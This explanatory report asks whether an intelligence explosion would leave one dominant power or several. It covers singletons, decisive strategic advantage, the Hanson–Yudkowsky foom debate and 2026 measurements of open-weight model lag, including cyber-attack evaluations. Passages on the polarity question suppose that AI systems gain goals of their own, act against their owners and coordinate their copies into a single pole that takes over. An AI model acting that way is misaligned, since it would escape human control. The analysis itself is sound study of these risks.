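# Whether a Singularity Would Be Unipolar or Multipolar: How Close Together Developers and Open Models Would Reach Superhuman AI

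## What would make an AI transition unipolar or multipolar?

A singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that it far surpasses human abilities in a short time. Writers who expect such a period disagree about how many parties would hold real power afterward. In a unipolar transition, a single developer, state or AI system becomes able to determine the future for everyone. In a multipolar transition, several independent actors have comparable AI, and none can overrule the others.

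*Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, from History of Information, traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good welcomed the prospect, and organism.earth's collection of his quotations opens with his claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

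Later writers applied the argument to software. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put the starting point at the moment when an AI becomes better at AI design than the team of programmers that developed it. From then on, each improvement also makes the AI better at improving itself, and a large population of fast-running AIs could get through many rounds in quick succession. This argument is about speed and leaves open how many teams reach the starting point and how far apart in time they reach it. An intelligence explosion that five companies enter in the same month would be very different from one that a single company enters two years before anybody else.

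### Singletons and decisive leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for the possible outcomes. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

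A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, or even a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another. A singleton may contain many different people and organisations with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom (1998) said in the mailing-list post *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* that the concept does not imply a unity of mind.

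All singletons can solve global coordination problems, for instance by stopping an arms race that no participant can safely quit alone. But a bad government would be harder to correct in a singleton. When one state among many is badly governed, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better model, and a singleton has no other states to do this. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

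A lead in AI is one way a transition could become unipolar, since an agency far enough ahead could keep everybody else from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis and stresses how demanding it is. The United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted.

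A decisive strategic advantage is a means of creating a singleton, a world with one authority at the top, but either can occur without the other. The holder of the advantage might decline to use it. Several equally strong powers might also found a singleton by treaty, in which case a multipolar transition would lead to one, perhaps decades later. "Unipolar" here is closer to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage than to the singleton, because it depends on whether somebody *could* decide for everyone.

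### Companies, states or AI systems

The answer to "how many poles?" also depends on what one counts, and writers on the subject count different things.

Developers are the obvious candidates because they build the systems. They are also unusually powerful for private firms. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes technology companies as comparable in power to countries in some respects. It cites a February 2026 remark by OpenAI researchers that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country.

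Mateusz counts states and asks whether AI could give one of today's superpowers a decisive advantage over the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves both possibilities open. It reports the argument that a state or a non-state actor could take over the world by reaching superintelligence first. It adds that a state which did so could turn international relations from anarchy, with no authority above governments, into hierarchy. Counting states can easily give a different answer from counting companies. Three American companies with similar capabilities would look multipolar if we count companies, but might look unipolar if we count states and Washington could give all three of them orders.

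*The Polarity Problem Draft* also counts actors, but it leaves out the humans and counts only artificial general intelligences. It assumes these are strategic, power-seeking agents that plan for themselves and will improve themselves if they can. This count matters only if AI systems come to have their own goals and pursue them against their owners' wishes, in which case it may be the only count that matters.

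How much the counts differ depends a good deal on how a developer releases its model. People can use a closed model only through the developer's own service. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead among closed models, and they held the top five places on the index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published in late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leads among open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the closed frontier.

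Suppose that one company's closed model is far better than any other, and that thousands of customers use it, including rival banks, political parties and armies. The world might feel multipolar on an ordinary day, because these rivals would have equally good tools. But the company could cut any customer off, or quietly serve some worse than others. The company, or whichever government can command it, would therefore have the power to overrule them.

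If the company publishes the weights, there is still only one model at the top, but everyone with a copy can retrain it for purposes the company never intended, and nobody can recall the copies. The company can no longer overrule anyone. But if the model has goals of its own that survive retraining, all the copies might work together as a single party, no matter whose machines they run on. The outcome could then be unipolar again, with the AI as the single pole instead of a human group.

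### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks arguing about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. They used the word "foom" for the event Yudkowsky expected, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him summarizing as "a fast, local increase in capability". Fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Local meant that a single AI would go from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else, mostly by its own efforts.

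Yudkowsky argued that progress would be fast because AI research done by AI feeds back on itself. He compared this to a bond investor, whose total grows linearly, *y = mt*, if the payments are spent, but compounds if they are used to buy more bonds, since *dy/dt = my* gives *y = e^(mt)*. Computing power was already growing exponentially with human researchers, whose brains stayed the same. Let *y* be the amount of research done so far, in suitable units, and let computing power be *e^y*. If the researchers themselves run on the latest computers, research proceeds at the rate *dy/dt = e^y*. The solution, *y = −ln(C − t)*, reaches infinity at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be very odd for the old curve to survive such a change, though he did not take the infinity literally.

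Speed alone would not produce a single winner. Yudkowsky's separate argument for locality was that an AI's improvements to itself, and the further gains built on them, would probably stay inside that AI. In 2008 nobody could buy a ready-made piece of another program's learning and plug it into a new AI, and he expected this to last. He argued that two AIs with different designs would represent the same thing, such as an apple, in incompatible ways, and that improvements to their source code would be even harder to trade.

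Hanson disagreed mainly because he thought useful technology rests on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. The test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and had set up a team to do that. If a head start in self-improving tools could put a small group ahead of everyone else, this group was well placed. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its ideas benefited the whole industry. Hanson has kept this view. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general.

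Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Gaps grow when past wins make the next win easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need inputs from one another. The form of life we descend from seems to have wiped out every alternative, whereas farming and industry spread far more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily in those later transitions. Hanson argued that AI designs would converge too, because most new technologies start in a wide variety of styles and then settle on a standard.

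Yudkowsky accepted the list. He added an item he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, and thought it explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Their remaining disagreement was largely about how much of AI depends on a few deep insights and how much on details that somebody has to work out.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the kind of AI that arrived. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, which is not far from how companies later trained language models. Yudkowsky pictured designs too different to share anything, but leading developers now use broadly similar architectures, and one company can train its model on the outputs of another's, a practice known as distillation. This removes much of the original reason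 to expect improvements to stay local, though the argument from recursion would apply just as well to a leader with a conventional architecture.

### How far ahead, and for how long

There are two ways to measure a lead. The lag is the time between a leader and a follower reaching the same level of capability. The capability gap is the difference between their levels on the same date. The two can change very differently over time, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

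Suppose a leader scores 100 at the start of the year and gains 2 points a month. After six months, AI takes over much of its research, and the pace rises to 10 points a month. A follower reaches each score three months after the leader.

| End of month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106 | 100 | 6 points | 3 months |
| 6 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 3 months |
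| 9 | 142 | 112 | 30 points | 3 months |
| 12 | 172 | 142 | 30 points | 3 months |

If progress becomes five times as fast and the follower stays three months behind, the gap grows from 6 points to 30, because at a steady pace the gap equals the lag multiplied by the pace. A follower that stayed 6 points behind would have cut its lag from three months to about 18 days. So when Artificial Analysis reports a wider gap in points between closed and open-weight models, the followers may have lost time, or the leaders may only have sped up. Raschka measures the lag directly, in days.

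Suppose 140 points is a capability threshold, a level at which AI can do something that changes the balance of power, such as replacing human AI researchers. The leader crosses it late in the ninth month and the follower late in the twelfth, so for three months only the leader has this ability. Whether the transition is unipolar depends on what the leader can finish in that time.

A leader can gain lasting power if its rivals' lag is longer than the time it needs to turn its lead into power that it would keep after they reach the same level. If the leader needs six weeks, a three-month lag is enough. If it needs two years to build factories and weapons, rivals three months behind will catch up 21 months before it finishes.

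Opinions vary widely on how quickly a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI may at some point let the leading actor extend its advantage worldwide and keep it indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an AI good enough to defeat rivals who have only today's systems may give no decisive advantage over rivals who are slightly behind. In KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

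Both quantities can also change during the race. A leader may use its first advantages to hold the others back, which lengthens the lag. Its rivals may steal the model, which *Against racing to AGI* argues current security cannot prevent when the thief is a state, or they may sabotage the project or even bomb it. Near the end of their debate, Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's claim that the core argument would survive a two-year takeoff. Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

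## How far behind the leaders are other developers and open models?

In 2026 several groups measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and their estimates range from about two months to about ten. Much of that spread arises because the groups used different scales to compare models released years apart and different rules for deciding when an open model had caught up.

### A common scale

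Raw test scores are a poor measure of how far one model is behind another. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, DeepSeek's model scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Judging by the mathematics alone, DeepSeek would seem to have nearly caught up, because both models were close to the maximum score.

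CAISI (2026) dealt with this by borrowing item response theory from the designers of exams, who use it to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p = σ(θ − δ)*, where *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))*.

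A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. As capability rises further, its chance of success rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. CAISI estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Tasks that nearly every strong model solves get a low difficulty, so they have little effect on how the strong models compare.

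CAISI scores capability on a scale where each 400 points means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plotted capability against release date and fitted one straight line to the record-setting American models and another to the record-setting Chinese ones. The American line was roughly eight months ahead. A direct comparison gives a similar gap, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

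The method gives every model a single number, so the result depends on the mix of tasks. CAISI weighted five domains equally: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. When it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, it fitted one scale for overall capability and another for cyber skills alone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, on overall capability, but matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on cyber.

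### When has a follower caught up?

The research group Epoch AI fits its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to results from many benchmarks. In May 2026 it used the index to compute how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months over the period.

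The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better", because every ECI score has a margin of error. Epoch accounted for this error by bootstrapping. It drew random samples from its own benchmark results, with replacement, and refitted the index to each sample. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the old leader in at least 5% of the samples, even if it lost in all the others. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

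Six months is probably the better guess. The 5% rule is a reasonable way to determine which lags the data can exclude, but it resolves every uncertainty in the follower's favour.

The capability gap supports the longer figure too. Epoch AI found that the best open model was on average 8 points below the frontier, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 eight and a half months later, so the frontier has been rising by 13 or 14 points a year. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is nearly seven months of progress.

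The size of the gap also depends on which release we count from. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 the previous November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight and a half months behind counting from GPT-5's release, or five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's. Describing a model as "about as good as a model from last August" tends to give the longer estimate.

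### The estimates

Several of the other estimates cover only cyber skills. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to work through step by step. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest short tasks, while the hardest needed a specialist with ten years' experience. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind.

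Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI built that version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Raschka, whose 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was cited earlier, used a general index from Artificial Analysis and also measured Amazon Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company.

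| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open model on each day, ECI | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
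| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

### Public and private tests

Developers can tune their models to a public benchmark, and its questions can end up in their training data. Both are much less likely with a private benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, open models reached a given score roughly 8 to 10 months after the first closed model did on the private ones, and 4 to 6 months after on the public ones. Epoch AI says its own estimate of the lag may be too low, partly because developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public tests.

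Developers' own reports also make the gap look smaller than independent tests do. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, estimated the gap at eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

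That private test is PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. According to CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real bugs, they scored 74% and 81%. OpenAI's own small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 41% on PortBench and 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, close to DeepSeek's scores, so DeepSeek's lower score on the private test is weak evidence that it trained for the public one. PortBench may just be harder, so that weaker models from any developer fall further behind on it. Private tests are often newer and harder as well as secret, and the difference of about four months between the lags on public and private tests probably mixes these effects.

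Private testing can also be unfair to open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run an open model through an outside hosting company, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's weights on cloud servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

### Different skills, different lags

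A follower can be close behind in one skill and far behind in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models seem to struggle more with long tasks than with short ones. In AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI had only a few such networks and treats this result as weaker evidence than those from its short tasks. It also could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

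Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, performed very differently across tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four benchmarks of coding, web research and office work in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 scored higher on this composite than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out only weeks earlier, though the analysts still preferred Fable for their daily work. On the general index that Raschka used, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

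Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it got to step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. It was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, but Kimi K3 never did. So within a few weeks of its release, one could have described Kimi K3 as ahead of a leading closed model, three months behind, or far behind.

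Measured skill also depends on how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) testers let a model process. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured cyber skill by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can do. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. But GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it process ten million tokens instead of two million. The length of tasks that models could do had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger allowance was equivalent to about ten months of progress. That is longer than almost any of the lags above, so there is good reason not to read much into a difference of a month or two between estimates.

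Most testers give every model the same token limit, but open models cost much less per token. At the prices AISI used, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, a user could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. On tasks where repeated attempts help, open models are therefore less far behind when compared at equal cost than at equal tokens.

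### The day of the measurement

A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind when Raschka wrote his article on 3 December. A follower that was 60 days behind at each release and released a model every 90 days would see its lag grow from 60 to 150 days between releases, averaging 105. Epoch AI's four months is an average of this kind, while the AISI figures and the lags usually quoted when a new model comes out are measured on release day.

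The size of the gap also depends on which followers one counts. CAISI compared countries, which in the spring of 2026 was nearly the same as comparing closed models with open ones, because the strongest Chinese models were mostly open. On Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.6 was slightly ahead of Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offered only as a service. But an American buyer who wanted an open model that wasn't Chinese had to settle for one much further behind. Amazon Ergo's lag of 177 days is almost twice the 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

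### Models that nobody outside has seen

Every estimate so far measures from when the public, or at least an outside tester, could use the closed model, but the company had it earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a gap of 114 days for Claude Fable, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026. Amazon released Ergo 175 days after the public release of Fable 5. Adding the 114 days puts Ergo more than nine months behind the point when Anthropic had a trained model of that level.

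Followers also delay releasing their models, so we should add only the difference between the two delays. Nobody has published good figures for the Chinese companies, but the leaders probably wait longer, because they do more safety testing and sometimes have commercial or security reasons to hold a model back. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as a second reason why its four-month estimate may be too low.

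This bias matters more for the question of a singularity than for most others. Ordinary customers care about the models they can buy, but a company can use an unreleased model for AI research as soon as it finishes training. The lead that could contribute to an intelligence explosion is therefore the gap between companies' internal models, which public benchmarks cannot measure.

### The closed leaders

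The gaps among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much smaller than those between closed and open models. Epoch AI's scores up to May 2026 show the lead moving from one company to another. OpenAI held it from August 2025 with GPT-5 (150.0). Google took it on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), and OpenAI took it back 23 days later with GPT-5.2 (153.7). On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both passed that score, with Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9). Google regained the lead on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) and held it for two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7).

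By late May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4, and the best models from Google and Anthropic were about 3 points lower. At 14 points a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. Even this order is uncertain, because Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, 155.8 to 167.5, includes the scores of both rivals' best models. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached two months before.

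Anthropic was stronger in the second half of the year. In August, Cloutier and colleagues thought it debatable whether Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the best closed model, and tested both. On the index that Raschka used, which is not comparable with the ECI, Anthropic's models were the first to reach the scores of the two leading open models, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fable 5 reached Ergo's 323 points in early June, and Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 on 1 September. By 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368.

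During the period Epoch's scores cover, a rival usually released a model as good as the leader's within weeks or a few months, so no developer seems to have been leaving the others behind. A much larger lead could exist only among unreleased models.

### Is the open-weight lag growing?

On general benchmarks the lag seems to have grown slightly, while on cyber tests it shrank, at least until the middle of 2026.

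The general figures come mainly from Epoch AI, which in October 2025 found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. By May 2026 the lag was four months and the gap 8 points. This change is small, and one slow spring for open models could explain it, because the first figure averages almost three years while the second covers only five months. But the comparison of 17 benchmarks also found a growing lag. It was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has increased since then on both public and private tests.

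On cyber, AISI found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, compared with 4 to 7 months for the models it tested in 2026. Barry's later estimate of 6 to 7 months doesn't clearly show that the lag has started to grow again, because he used different tests and a different model, and his range overlaps with AISI's 2026 range. CAISI's overall estimate also fell, from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but these models came from different companies and were released less than two months apart, so the drop is little evidence of a trend.

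Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, for early scaling, reasoning and agents. They argue that in each era, open models take half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. In their account, a leading company makes an advance, the others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance. OpenAI began the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024, and an open model matched it 8.5 months later. In the era of agents, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

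Three eras are very few data points, and the numbers depend on what one counts as the start of each. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks. By that measure, the lag fell by less than a third from the previous era. The starting figure is also debatable. Cloutier and colleagues date the match with o1-preview to an updated version of R1 in May 2025, but by Raschka's measure the original R1 was only 130 days behind in January. His other release-day figures show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

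Leaders now release more models before followers catch up. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 213 days in the first era. In 2023, a follower four months behind was often still trying to match the leaders' newest model. In 2026, by the time a follower with the same lag had matched a model, the leaders had usually released two more.

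All these measurements give the age of the level that open models have reached today, but the risk of a unipolar transition depends on how long today's leader will stay ahead. The two can differ when the leader makes a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. The capability gap widened the day Anthropic announced it, but the measured lag did not change, because open models were still exactly as far behind the older models they had matched. Followers who stayed five months behind the old trend would have needed about a year to reach the new level, and the measured lag would have shown this only at the end of that year. Within about five months, however, Z.ai had an open model that could build complete attacks on its own, as Fasano and colleagues report, although an aggregate lag cannot show how closely it matched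 Mythos Preview.

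## How long did rivals take to match particular breakthroughs?

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) defines the forward-looking gap as the time from the day a new ability appears until a rival matches it. In July 2026, this gap looked much longer than the usual backward-looking one. The best Chinese model had reached a level that American models had passed about five months earlier, but on the trends of the time, Chinese developers would need eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

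Nobody can measure how long rivals will take to match a current leader until they have done it, but for older breakthroughs we can look up the dates. The lags below run from one public announcement to the next, so they leave out any time a company spent using its model in private.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. No other company had a model as good until Google made Gemini Ultra available in February 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March, so closed rivals took 11 to 12 months to catch up.

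Open-weight models took longer, and how much longer depends on how close the match must be. Cloutier and colleagues took four tests typical of the period (school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice questions), scaled each so that the best result by any model of the period was 100, and averaged the four scores. In mid-2023 Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9, far below even GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, at 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B, which many people regarded as the first open model in GPT-4's class, scored 86 in July 2024. DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1 that December, nearly level with the 95.5 of GPT-4o, the newest model in the GPT-4 line. Open models therefore took 16 months from GPT-4's release to roughly match it, and 21 months to closely match its successor.

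Catching up was unusually easy in those months. OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster, so the frontier hardly rose. Open developers still needed well over a year to reach it.

### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek was the first rival to respond, 69 days later, with a preview of its own reasoning model, available only as an online service. Google followed 98 days after OpenAI's release with an experimental version of Gemini. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek published the weights of R1.

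In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched the full version of o1 on competition mathematics, 46 days after OpenAI released that model. R1 was still 12.1 points behind on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built for this period, which covers more than mathematics. On that composite, the gap closed only with the May 2025 update, R1-0528.

When CAISI ran both versions of R1 on the same tests, the January original nearly matched the update on knowledge but was much worse at tasks that take many steps. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the original scored 87.5% and the update 89.0%. On the bug-fixing test SWE-Bench Verified, the score rose from 25.4% to 44.6%, and on a set of hacking puzzles from 16.7% to 35.5%. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stock market panic it caused, and the original's weakness at tasks with many steps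 may be the reason.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. This earned it 35 points out of 42 by OpenAI's count, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini two days later. The Olympiad's graders had marked Gemini's proofs, while OpenAI had asked former medallists to mark its model's proofs.

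The two-day gap reflects when the companies announced their results and is almost no evidence of a difference in ability. Both companies first saw the problems in the same week, and their models solved the same number of them, so this is about as close to a tie as any case on record.

An open-weight model reached OpenAI's score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad after 131 days. DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025 and reported that it had also solved five of the six problems. This result is weaker evidence than a score earned in July because the problems and their solutions had been public for four months. The match was also incomplete because DeepSeek's model specialized in mathematical proof, whereas OpenAI described its own as a general-purpose reasoning model.

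### The cyber models of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. The model was far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which showed a similar improvement.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, exactly 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and published the weights later that month. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked it third. The top three models came from three different companies and were within three points of one another, and six companies had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead*. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks for the launch, but scaling01 pointed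 out that none of them tested cyber skills or seriously tested mathematics.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testers, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills on 23 July. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, and the two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

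The best models achieved the most severe kind of exploit on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. A model with a true success rate of a few per cent could easily fail all 41 times, but one with a rate anywhere near the leaders' 49% would be very unlikely to. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks.

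Whether one success in ten counts as a match depends on the use. An attacker who can easily retry needs only one attempt to work. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had planted a way in. On a real network, someone would have a good chance of noticing nine failed attempts. The exploit result is stronger evidence of a gap, because Kimi K3 never succeeded at that task.

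The assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests. The American models were tested with their safeguards off to measure their maximum ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So for someone who wants to misuse a model, the practical gap is probably smaller than the gap in ability.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 95% in October on a cyber benchmark where Kimi K3 had scored 58% and a specialised rival 93%, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Scores this close to the benchmark's ceiling cannot show whether the model has also learned the severe exploits that Kimi K3 failed at.

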